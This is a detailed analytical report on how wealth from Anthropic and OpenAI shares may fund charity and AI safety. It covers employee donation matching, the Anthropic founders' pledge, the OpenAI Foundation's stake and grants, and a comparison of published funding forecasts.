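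A donor could deduct gifts of shares worth up to 30% of her income each year and carry any unused deduction forward for five years. An employee who earned $400,000 a year and gave $1 million of shares could therefore deduct $120,000 in each of six years, or $720,000 in all, and would lose the rest. If she gave in a year when she also sold a large block of shares, her higher income might let her use the whole deduction. So employees have a reason to put their shares into an account when their tax bill is highest and choose the charities later.

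The owner of donated shares also may not control their votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists about 4.6 million shares that donor-advised funds own but Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, votes under irrevocable proxies. The donors have given up the economic value of those shares.

Once the sponsor can sell the shares, it invests the proceeds or holds them as cash until the donor recommends a grant. The sponsor can reject a recommendation, but it usually approves one if the recipient is an eligible charity. American law doesn't require an account to pay out a minimum amount each year, whereas private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets annually.

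Donor-advised funds as a whole pay out much more than that. The National Philanthropic Trust, which compiles yearly statistics on them, put their payout rate at about 24% for 2023. It divides the year's grants by the accounts' assets at the end of the previous year, so money that enters and leaves an account within the same year raises the rate.

An average over all accounts also hides the ones that pay out little or nothing. Suppose a sponsor has 1,000 accounts of $100,000 each, all of which pay out 24% a year. A new donor then opens an account with $1 billion and grants 2% of it in the first year. The typical account still pays out 24%, but the sponsor's overall payout rate falls to 4%. Anyone who used the old average to predict the new donor's first-year grants would expect $240 million instead of $20 million.

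New Anthropic accounts could easily start that slowly. Their owners have demanding jobs, and many of them have never given away large sums. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all early on, because they are busy and have too many options. But someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has an unusually strong reason to give soon.

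The shares were also hard to sell until Anthropic's listing. In May 2025 the company offered to buy back shares from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million. A charity or sponsor that held unlisted shares generally had to wait for a similar offer or a private buyer Anthropic would accept.

Manifund proposed a way round the delay. In its example, an employee wants to give $100,000 to MATS, the mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. She contributes $25,000 of her shares and Anthropic adds $75,000. Another donor, who wants his future giving to rise with Anthropic's value, swaps $100,000 in cash for the financial interest in those shares. MATS gets the money at once, and the second donor bears the risk until the shares can be sold. Such swaps speed up giving only while there are donors with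 spare cash, and they add no new money at the time of the exchange, because the second donor could have granted his $100,000 elsewhere.

### The founders' pledge

The founders' pledge became widely known in January 2026, later than the employees' programme. Fortune (2026) reported it alongside Dario Amodei's warning that AI was concentrating wealth on a scale comparable to John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, and that most of AI's economic effects were still to come. Concern about inequality could lead a donor to fund poverty relief as readily as AI safety. Gamboa (2026) reports Daniela Amodei's view that philanthropy is part of how the company should be run, in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*.

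Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion at the time, so the seven founders' promise to give away 80 percent was worth about $21 billion. By the listing ten months later, it was worth more than five times as much.

Accounts of the pledge differ on what the 80% applies to. Fortune and Gamboa describe it as a share of the founders' wealth, while KSL and Takvim describe it as a share of their Anthropic stock. The difference is small as long as nearly all their wealth is in that stock. It would grow if a founder sold stock and made a second fortune with the proceeds, because a pledge of wealth would cover that fortune and a pledge of stock might not.

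### Which promises are binding

Shares that a donor has already transferred to a charity or a donor-advised fund are the most secure. The donor can't reclaim them, and if she later has doubts, she can only delay the grants or redirect them to other charities. The shares could still lose value before the charity or fund sells them.

Signed employee pledges are weaker than completed gifts because, as UA.News notes, the final amount still depends on whether employees carry them out. But if an employee on the early terms abandons a $1 million pledge, her chosen charities also lose $3 million from Anthropic, which gives her a strong reason to keep it. The company has set aside shares to meet its side of the pledges made before 30 September 2026, but it will donate them only if the employee gives first.

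The founders' pledge is weaker in law. Anthropic's prospectus describes it as non-binding and revocable, according to Takvim. The founders are bound mostly by their reputations, since all seven are well known and journalists can check their public promise against later share sales and gifts. The Giving What We Can pledge has no legal force either. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that prominent effective altruists had drifted away from their values before. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and also a severe critic of the movement, nevertheless expects Anthropic's employees to honour most of what they have promised.

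Private intentions are the least secure. An employee who plans to give away most of her money but has told no one can freely change her mind. The sums may still be large, because the company would match gifts of only up to half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later employee's, so anyone who means to give more has to do so without a match.

The larger promises were mostly the less secure ones. In early 2026 the founders' revocable pledge alone was worth roughly $21 billion, while the shares already given away were probably worth far less.

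### What the existing funders own

Jaan Tallinn, for years the second-largest donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The round raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million (Äripäev, *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025). The size of his stake is not public. If the valuation included the new money, the round's investors together bought about 20% of the company, so Tallinn could have bought at most that much in the round.

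Tallinn's percentage has fallen since, because each time Anthropic issued new shares to raise money, existing holders owned a smaller part of a more valuable company. He told Äripäev that several funding rounds had diluted his investment firm's stake considerably. Even half a percent of Anthropic, a hypothetical figure, would have been worth $915 million at the September 2025 valuation. The year before, Äripäev had estimated his entire wealth at €474 million.

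Anthropic named Dustin Moskovitz as an investor in the same round when it announced the funding in May 2021, but did not disclose how much he invested. His shares matter here to the extent that he or Good Ventures has kept them and will use them to fund grants.

Bankman-Fried led the next round, in 2022, with money from his companies. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares he bought in 2024 to repay creditors, so those shares will not fund any grants.

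A higher share price therefore enriches at least some established funders as well as the new ones, but not in the same proportion. Suppose the main funder has $20 billion, including $1 billion in Anthropic shares, and a group of new donors has $20 billion entirely in those shares. If the price doubles, the main funder has $21 billion and the new donors have $40 billion, so the main funder holds 34% of the total, down from 50%. If the price halves instead, the main funder has $19.5 billion and the new donors have $10 billion, so the main funder holds 66%.

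## The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI staff as donors, from October 2025

Hundreds of Anthropic employees can each decide where their donated shares go. At OpenAI, far more of the wealth meant for charity belongs to one organisation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The nonprofit became the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets after a reorganisation in October 2025. Probably only a small part of its grants so far would count as AI safety as existing funders define it. Many OpenAI employees are also rich enough to be large donors, but little is known about what they give or to whom.

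### How the nonprofit came to own a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026). After its chief executive, Sam Altman, was briefly fired in late 2023, OpenAI began to explore structures that could have weakened or ended the nonprofit's control. More than 60 organisations joined a coalition to oppose this because they wanted the nonprofit's assets to keep serving the public, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*.

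On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation it had negotiated with regulators. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued this stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The foundation holds only a minority of the shares but controls the company through its right to appoint the directors.

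Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the company's. When the reorganisation took effect, nearly all the foundation's other directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. One exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's safety committee.

The foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Its tax filing for 2025 valued these rights at $26.8 billion and the shares it already owned at $140.2 billion, a total of $167 billion, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million.

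Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 26% stake would then be worth $325 billion, but the foundation's percentage has probably fallen because OpenAI has issued new shares. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, so the new investors received about 14% of the company. Unless the foundation had some protection against dilution, its 26% became about 22%. After a small further adjustment for the November round, the stake would be worth about $275 billion. The same method gives $190 billion for March, which is close to the figure in *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction* (2026).

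### The stake, the commitment and the yearly plan

The foundation could in theory spend its whole stake on charity, but it has promised far less. When it announced the reorganisation, it committed $25 billion, about 9% of the stake's estimated value in November 2026, to two programmes, one for health and one for "AI resilience". It set no deadline, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that in December 2025 the foundation still had not said how quickly it would grant the money.

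The law does not set a deadline either. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, and public charities have no minimum yearly payout. For a private foundation with assets of $167 billion, the 5% minimum would be more than $8 billion a year. The Foundation's status also matters for its stake, because a private foundation and its insiders together generally may not own more than 20% of a business.

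The third figure is the only one with a date. On 24 March 2026, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Some of this counts towards the $25 billion, so adding the two figures would count that part twice. Even if all of it counted, spending the $25 billion at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. The $1 billion is 0.6% of the assets the foundation held at the end of 2025.

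The plan is still about 130 times as large as the $7.6 million the nonprofit granted in 2024. About a quarter of the 2024 money went to recognisable AI safety work. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for the University of California, Berkeley, to study "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control.

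Taylor said the $1 billion would go to life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. He did not say how much each would get, and news reports emphasised different areas. Beaty's headline presented the money as a response to job losses, while Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* described it as being for biological threats and economic disruption.

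OpenAI the company also makes its own gifts. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to help operators of essential American services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That money is separate from the foundation's $1 billion, and some of the help is AI tools and training. A much smaller gift is closer to the work that AI safety funders support. In February 2026 the company gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. The institute, not OpenAI, selects the projects, which typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million each, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

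### What "AI resilience" covers

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the foundation to run the AI resilience programme. He compares AI with fire and electricity. Building codes, hydrants and fire brigades made cities safer from fire, and insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing made electricity safer. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he argues that AI needs a similar set of protections across society, and needs them within years.

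This is a broader goal than the one most AI safety researchers work on. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle". Altman expressed a similar view when he announced Zaremba's new job, saying Zaremba had many ideas about how to build "a new kind of AI safety".

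Zaremba's programme starts with four areas:

- *AI model safety* covers independent testing of AI systems, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and research on alignment.
- *Bio-resilience* aims to prevent engineered pandemics and limit the damage from any that occur. It favours defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and systems that clean indoor air.
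- *Cyber-resilience* focuses on organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks as well as large companies can.
- *AI's impact on young people* pays first for independent research on how AI affects children's relationships, learning and development.

AI model safety closely matches what Coefficient Giving, the main funder, calls visibility and safeguards. Coefficient Giving also funds work that overlaps with bio-resilience, but it treats most pandemic defences as biosecurity, a separate field with its own grants. Cyber-resilience is only partly AI safety. Existing funders would count research on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but better security for a small hospital is mostly ordinary cybersecurity. Existing AI safety funders rarely fund research on children and chatbots because they concentrate on catastrophic risks.

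The foundation's choice of staff suggests that its AI safety decisions will be fairly independent of Coefficient Giving. It hired Jacob Trefethen from there, but to run life sciences, where he had overseen more than $500 million of grants. Zaremba and Anna Makanju, who runs the civil society programme, both came from OpenAI. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down could therefore get a fresh judgement from the foundation, though from people with close ties to an AI company. In March 2026 the foundation was still looking for an executive director.

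### Grants up to December 2026

The foundation's first large grants had little to do with AI safety. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community groups through its People-First AI Fund. Nearly 3,000 organisations had applied.

The fund's second wave, worth $9.5 million, went mostly to health organisations. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) lists among the recipients Dollar For, which helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the fund gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026, including a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable and a legal aid office in California that is testing AI for taking on new clients.

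Health has received more than any other area with published totals. The foundation announced its first $100 million of life-science grants in April 2026, when it launched a programme on Alzheimer's disease. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers anywhere can use. One recipient, OpenADMET, will create open data for predicting how the body absorbs and distributes drugs.

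Zaremba wrote, some time after the April grants, that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million for its AI resilience programme, but he did not divide the sum among his four areas. The foundation also started a programme called Jobs and Economic Futures, whose grant total is unclear.

| Purpose | Amounts announced | AI safety in the existing funders' sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and controlling AI systems | Part of the $130M for AI resilience | Yes |
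| Biosecurity | Part of the same $130M | Mostly a separate field |
| Cyber-defence | Part of the same $130M | Partly |
| Child safety | Part of the same $130M | Mostly no |
| Jobs | Unclear | No |
| Health | $225M, plus most of the $9.5M wave | No |
| Community groups, arts and journalism | $90.5M, plus the rest of the $9.5M wave | No |

The foundation has committed more money than these announcements cover. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report from 4 December, says that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The foundation therefore seems to have met its target early for commitments, but not yet for payments. The announcements from April onwards total about $415 million, so the purpose of the remaining $585 million or so is unclear.

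Because so much is unexplained, any estimate of the AI safety part has to be rough. If Zaremba's four areas receive equal amounts, model safety gets a quarter of the resilience money. Counting some of the biosecurity and cyber work as well might raise the AI safety part to half. The size of the resilience programme is the larger uncertainty:

| Assumption about the $1 billion | AI resilience | Of which AI safety |
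|---|---|---|
| Resilience gets only the $130M Zaremba mentioned, and a quarter is AI safety | $130M | $33M |
| Resilience gets the same share of the total as of the announced grants (31%), and a quarter to a half is AI safety | $313M | $78M to $157M |
| Resilience also gets all the unexplained money, and half is AI safety | $715M | $358M |

The middle row is the most plausible. The third leaves nothing for the jobs programme or further health grants, so it is best read as an upper limit. On the middle estimate, the foundation's AI safety grants would equal about 8% to 16% of what Coefficient Giving was on course to commit in 2026. Even the lowest estimate is slightly more than the roughly $29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AI in 2025. So the foundation is probably already one of the larger AI safety funders, though still far smaller in this field than Coefficient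 Giving.

If the OpenAI Foundation granted 1% of a $275 billion stake each year and spent a third of that on AI model safety, the field would get over $900 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving's 2026 pace. The foundation is wealthy enough to do this but has not promised anything of the kind.

### How the foundation could turn shares into cash

Nearly all the foundation's assets are shares in an unlisted company, which a charity can't use to pay salaries. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025, awarded $41 million that year, and has since paid out several hundred million dollars. The source of this cash is unclear.

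Before OpenAI lists on the stock market, the foundation can sell shares to private investors. Selling $1 billion a year should be easy, since OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single day in October 2025. Selling $25 billion quickly would be much harder. In autumn 2026 OpenAI hoped to raise at least $30 billion, but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand. A large sale by the foundation would compete for the same investors, and directors who sit on both boards would have to decide whose need came first.

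OpenAI could also buy the shares back, but it has little cash to spare. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, and $40 billion more than it took in during 2027. Money for a buyback would probably have to come from new investors, who would rather see it spent on computing power.

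The foundation could also avoid an immediate sale by borrowing against its shares or giving them directly to grantees. A loan would carry interest, and the lender might demand early repayment if the shares fell in value. Giving shares would suit a university that can wait several years, but not a small research group that has to pay its staff every month.

A listing would make all of this easier. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), but later delayed the plan. As of the latest report, in November, observers expected the listing in 2027 (Interfax-Ukraine, *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*). After a listing, insiders usually can't sell their shares during a lock-up period, which often lasts about six months. After that, the foundation could regularly sell small amounts on the stock exchange.

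At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the OpenAI Foundation would have to sell about 2% of the company, or 9% of its own stake, to raise the full $25 billion. If the price halved first, it would have to sell 18% of its stake. A bigger concern may be that investors might take share sales by the organisation that controls OpenAI as a sign that insiders think the price is too high. The Foundation could reduce this risk by publishing a fixed sales schedule in advance and linking the sales to its grants.

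### OpenAI staff as donors

More than 600 current and former employees took part in the October 2025 share sale. OpenAI let each sell up to $30 million of shares, and about 75 sold the maximum, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Those 75 therefore received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged roughly $8 million each. Staff must hold their shares for two years before selling, so for many this was the first chance to sell since ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*.

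Some sellers put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds. The number of people who did this, the value of their shares and the charities they have in mind are not public.

For several years, OpenAI employees who wanted to donate their shares mostly could not. The company had opened donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and made at least one exception in 2023, according to AllMind AI, which summarises news reports. OpenAI said it later restricted donations because its unusual structure required tight control over who owned its shares. The restrictions were costly for would-be donors, because giving shares directly saves capital gains tax, which can increase what the charity receives by up to 40%.

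In November 2025, OpenAI told current and former staff in a memo that they could again donate eligible shares, about 18 months later than they had expected, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the delay was especially troubling because OpenAI had used the donation program to attract recruits. Some employees had received six-figure share grants in 2019 that could by then fund donations of millions of dollars.

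There is no public evidence that OpenAI matches employees' gifts with its own shares. Without a match, charities receive $1 million from a $1 million gift of shares, rather than the $4 million they would receive under Anthropic's early terms. OpenAI staff also have less reason to make a formal pledge if no match depends on it. OpenAI's founders have not made a joint promise like the one made by Anthropic's seven co-founders.

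The evidence about which causes OpenAI employees support is even weaker. The best available is registration for the February 2026 effective altruism conference, where OpenAI and three other AI companies together had fewer than half as many people registered as Anthropic. This suggests that OpenAI's staff have weaker ties than Anthropic's to effective altruism, which has supplied many AI safety donors, but someone can care about AI safety without attending the movement's conferences. Former employees who left over safety concerns might be especially willing to fund the field, and some still own shares.

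If the people who sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 gave away a tenth of the proceeds, and a tenth of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive $66 million. Spread over several years, that would be modest next to the main funder's grants, but it would come from many separate donors. Both percentages are guesses, and the real sum could easily be several times larger or close to nothing.

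## Forecasts of the new money, December 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic's staff have said little more in public about their giving plans than OpenAI's staff have, but many outsiders have estimated how much they will give. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the estimates ranged from $250 million in total to $100 billion a year for both companies together. They differ partly because forecasters measured different things. Some added up promises, others estimated a year's grants, and very few estimated how much would go to AI safety.

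### The calculation behind every forecast

A complete forecast of yearly AI safety grants multiplies six numbers:

grants per year = V × s × p × k × y × a

V is the company's value, and s is the fraction of it that prospective donors own. They have promised a fraction p of their shares to charity and will give a fraction k of what they promised. The payout rate y is the fraction of the charitable pool that they grant in a year, and a is the fraction of those grants that goes to AI safety.

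Suppose a company is worth $900 billion, and its founders own 13% of it and have promised to give away 80% of their stake, or $94 billion. If they honor half of that promise, the pool for grants is $47 billion. At a payout rate of 10%, they grant $4.7 billion a year. If a fifth of that goes to AI safety, the field gets about $940 million a year, close to what Coefficient Giving was on course to commit in 2026. At a payout rate of 2%, it would get less than $190 million.

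Errors multiply too, so if each of the six numbers could be half or double its true value, the result could be anywhere from 1/64 of the right answer to 64 times it. Independent errors would partly cancel, making the typical error a factor of about 5.5 (2 to the power of √6). But the errors may be linked. For example, donors who expect the share price to keep rising have a reason to hold on to their shares, so a high V can go with a low y.

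### The first guesses

In early December 2025, news broke that Anthropic had hired a law firm to prepare for a stock market listing. Fortune (2025) put the company's value at close to $300 billion. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio, who was deciding how much to donate that year, reasoned in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that Anthropic's early employees included many effective altruists, whose donations could add billions of dollars in funding.

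Kaufman estimated none of the other factors. His argument for giving early required only that a charity's funding would soon rise steeply. In his example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he is already giving it $100,000 this year. Giving another $100,000 this year would increase the charity's funding by 9%, while giving it next year would increase funding by only 1%. He also listed what could go wrong: Anthropic could fail, the listing could take years, or the employees could prefer other causes.

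One reader calculated that a tenfold rise in effective altruists' giving across all causes, from about $900 million to $9 billion a year, would require 3% of Anthropic's value in one year. If founders and staff owned 30% of the company, they would have to give away a tenth of their shares that year.

Another forum commenter expected "10 new OpenPhils in the next 2-6 years". The commenter started from a company value of $350 billion and assumed employees owned 6% of it, or $21 billion, though 12% to 20% would not have been surprising. A critic replied that if effective altruists held half of the $21 billion and gave away half of their shares, donations would total about $5 billion. Open Philanthropy was spending about $1 billion a year, so $5 billion over two to six years would be roughly one new OpenPhil.

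The commenter then explained that "ten" was meant to convey a feeling, but said the total might be higher, partly because employees might own 15% of the company and Anthropic had promised some of them a three-to-one match. With both changes, the critic's method gives $13 billion from employees and $39 billion from the company, or $52 billion. Spread over five years, that is about ten OpenPhils. So the claim was arithmetically possible, but only if every employee who donated had the match that Anthropic reserved for early staff.

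A similar exchange produced the lowest forecast. One participant assumed that effective altruists held $20 billion of Anthropic shares, that 75% of them would follow through, and that those who did would give half, for a total of $7.5 billion. A sceptic thought the 50% figure was ten times too high and expected $250 million to $1 billion in total, mostly in the first few years. The sceptic was relying on an imperfect memory of a survey in which the typical person who had taken a well-paid job to donate gave about 5% of their income.

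That survey is a poor guide to giving by Anthropic's employees. A person who gives 5% of a salary has to live on the rest, but an early employee with $50 million of shares does not need most of them, and she loses the company's match if she gives nothing. The founders' pledge also makes the forecast look too low. It was worth about $21 billion in January 2026, so fulfilling even a twentieth of it would mean giving about $1 billion.

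### Forecasts from the founders' pledge

Transformer published the best-known calculation of the pledge's value in March 2026. It used Forbes's estimate that each of the seven founders owned about 1.8% of Anthropic, which investors had just valued at $380 billion. Eighty per cent of each stake was worth roughly $5.4 billion, or $37.8 billion for all seven. Transformer compared this with Coefficient Giving's grants, which had totalled about a tenth as much over its entire history. However, the founders can revoke their pledge, while charities have already received those grants.

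In April, a forum essay on the shortage of grantmakers repeated the $37.8 billion figure. An automatically generated summary below the essay described the money as tens of billions of dollars for AI safety, although the founders had promised it to charity in general.

The larger figure that people associate with this essay, $100 billion to $200 billion, comes from one of its readers. Traders on a speculative futures market were then pricing Anthropic at $850 billion, which made the founders' pledge worth about $85 billion. The reader checked that price against OpenAI's valuation, which was about 28 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion, so the same multiple gave $840 billion. The reader then reached the larger figure by adding amounts for employees, investors close to effective altruism and further growth in the share price, without saying how much each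 contributed.

### Two estimates of the part for AI safety

Only two of the forecasts give a figure for how much would go to the causes that AI safety funders support. In March 2026 a donation adviser guessed that about 10% of Anthropic's value would go to longtermist causes, which include AI safety. That would be $100 billion if the company was worth $1 trillion. The adviser warned that these were quick guesses and might be totally wrong.

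A more detailed estimate followed later in the year, after Anthropic's next funding round. It divides the company among its owners and gives a guess for how much of each group's stake would pay for good AI safety work:

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part of their stake that would fund good AI safety work | Result, as a share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 24% | 14% | 3.4% |
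| Investors | 66% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| All | 100% | | 7.4% |

The 3.5% for investors assumes that AI safety donors hold 5% of the investors' shares and will donate 70% of their holdings well. The forecaster rounded the total down to 7%, which would be $68 billion at a company value of $965 billion. Nearly a third of that money would come from investors, some of whom, such as Jaan Tallinn, already fund the field.

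Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their wealth, and the forecaster thought staff had pledged 65% of their shares. For both groups, the forecaster expected roughly a fifth of the promised money to reach good AI safety work. The 65% is surprisingly high, because Anthropic matches gifts only up to half of an employee's shares. It may include the company's matching shares, or pledges beyond the limit. The estimate of a fifth depends on what the forecaster counted as good work, and someone with a broader definition of AI safety would expect more.

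### The third wave

The forecast that reached the widest audience came from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026, Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* compared the coming AI donors with earlier generations of rich American philanthropists and estimated that they would want to spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year. She added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic founders' pledge and Anthropic employees' donations:

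- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders owned about 13% of a company worth $900 billion and had promised 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees had about $60 billion in or promised to donor-advised funds. Ransohoff had found an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion from when the company was worth $350 billion, and increased it to reflect the higher value.

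The total is $370 billion, and a 10% payout rate gives $37 billion a year. For the upper figure, she doubled both companies' values and raised the payout rate to 15%. This gives $111 billion, which she rounded to $100 billion. She called these amounts intended spending and said that actual spending could be much lower.

Ransohoff's forecast is weakest for the OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for about 60% of her pool. She assumes the foundation would grant 10% of its part of the pool each year, or $22 billion, but the foundation itself plans to grant about $1 billion. Using the foundation's figure lowers the total for both companies from $37 billion to $16 billion a year. In both totals, $15 billion comes from Anthropic's founders and employees. A forecast reported in the Financial Times is also $15 billion a year, though it may use different inputs.

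Later estimates differ mainly in which donors they include. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's, reports The Economist's figure of $430 billion for charity from the two listings, which is close to Ransohoff's total. In August Pirate Wires (2026) estimated that employees and founders had pledged well over $100 billion of shares. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* counts only money for causes that effective altruists favour.

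The table breaks the main forecasts down by factor. A dash means the forecaster gave no number, and "all" means the forecaster assumed, usually without saying so, that donors would give everything they promised.

| Forecast | Company value (V) | Owned by donors (s) | Promised (p) | Kept (k) | Payout (y) | To AI safety (a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, December 2025 | $300B | – | – | – | – | – | Billions |
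| "10 new OpenPhils" | $350B | 6%, perhaps 12–20% | – | – | Over 2–6 years | – | About $10B a year |
| The critic's reply | $350B | 3% (half of the 6%) | 50% | All | Over 2–6 years | – | $5B in total |
| The sceptic's reply | – | $20B of shares | 5% | 75% | Mostly early | – | $0.25B–$1B in total |
| Transformer, March 2026 | $380B | 12.6% | 80% | All | – | – | $37.8B in total |
| Donation adviser, March 2026 | $1,000B | – | – | – | – | 10% of V, for all longtermist causes | $100B in total |
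| Reader of the April essay | $850B | 12.6% (founders) | 80% | All | – | – | $85B, or $100B–$200B with other donors and growth |
| Ransohoff, Anthropic | $900B | 13% (founders) | 80%, plus $60B from staff | All | 10% | – | $15B a year |
| Ransohoff, OpenAI Foundation | $850B | 26% | 100% | All | 10% | – | $22B a year |
| Estimate by type of owner, 2026 | $965B | 100% | – | – | – | 7% of V | $68B in total |

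### Which factors cause the disagreement

Anthropic's value changed fastest, rising from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in just over a year (Fortune, 2026). Revenue explains much of the rise. When Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June 2026, it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, more than double the previous quarter's (Fortune, 2026). It also said that a legal dispute with the American government could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. By September the listing was expected to value the company at up to $2 trillion, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

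Forecasters disagreed about the value of the founders' pledge mainly because they wrote in different months. Transformer calculated $38 billion, the forum reader $85 billion and Ransohoff about $94 billion before rounding. If all three had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, their results would have been between $97 billion and $100 billion. Forbes later estimated each founder's wealth at $15.5 billion, which makes the pledge worth $86.8 billion. This is somewhat below that range because the founders' percentage stakes had apparently shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares.

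Forecasters disagree far more about the staff. They guess that employees own between 6% and 24% of Anthropic, and that employees will give or have promised between 5% and 65% of those shares. If Anthropic is worth $965 billion, multiplying the two lowest guesses gives $3 billion in donations, and multiplying the two highest gives $150 billion. Anthropic knows how many shares its employees have pledged, so it could have settled most of this disagreement by publishing the number.

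No company could settle the last two factors, the payout rate and the share that goes to AI safety. Only Ransohoff stated a payout rate, and she took it from averages for existing foundations and donor-advised funds. The only published evidence on AI safety's share is one forecaster's judgement that it is about a fifth of what donors have promised.

### What staff could sell before the listing

Most of this wealth could not become grants in 2026 because Anthropic's contracts generally barred employees and investors from selling their shares or borrowing against them. Employees mostly had to wait for a *tender offer*, in which a company lets them sell a limited number of shares to chosen buyers at a set price.

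Anthropic opened a tender offer in late February 2026, less than two weeks after it closed a funding round at a $380 billion valuation. Current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares. Anthropic had already bought back shares in May 2025, although Transformer described the 2026 offer as employees' first chance to sell. The price was the same as in the funding round, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*.

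The sale was complete by early April, and several investors had received fewer shares than they wanted. TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, explains that employees had offered fewer shares than the programme could buy because they wanted to keep more until the listing. Keeping the shares was a sensible financial decision, since the company's value more than doubled within months, but it left employees with less cash to donate.

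The donation adviser, who relied partly on private information, reported that employees sold about $5 billion of shares for themselves, up to $10 million each, while their donor-advised funds (charitable accounts) sold only $250 million. The employees would have liked the funds to sell more, but a separate cap prevented it. The adviser didn't know whether Anthropic or the funds' provider had set that cap.

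Even $250 million is about 70% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. But employees could recommend grants from these accounts to any charity, and nobody has published how much of the money went to AI safety.

The adviser concluded that Anthropic's staff would not give on a large scale before the company listed, but would probably start giving to longtermist causes at Coefficient Giving's scale or above three to nine months afterwards. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so the forecast implies a start between February and August 2027. The delay fits KSL's report that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

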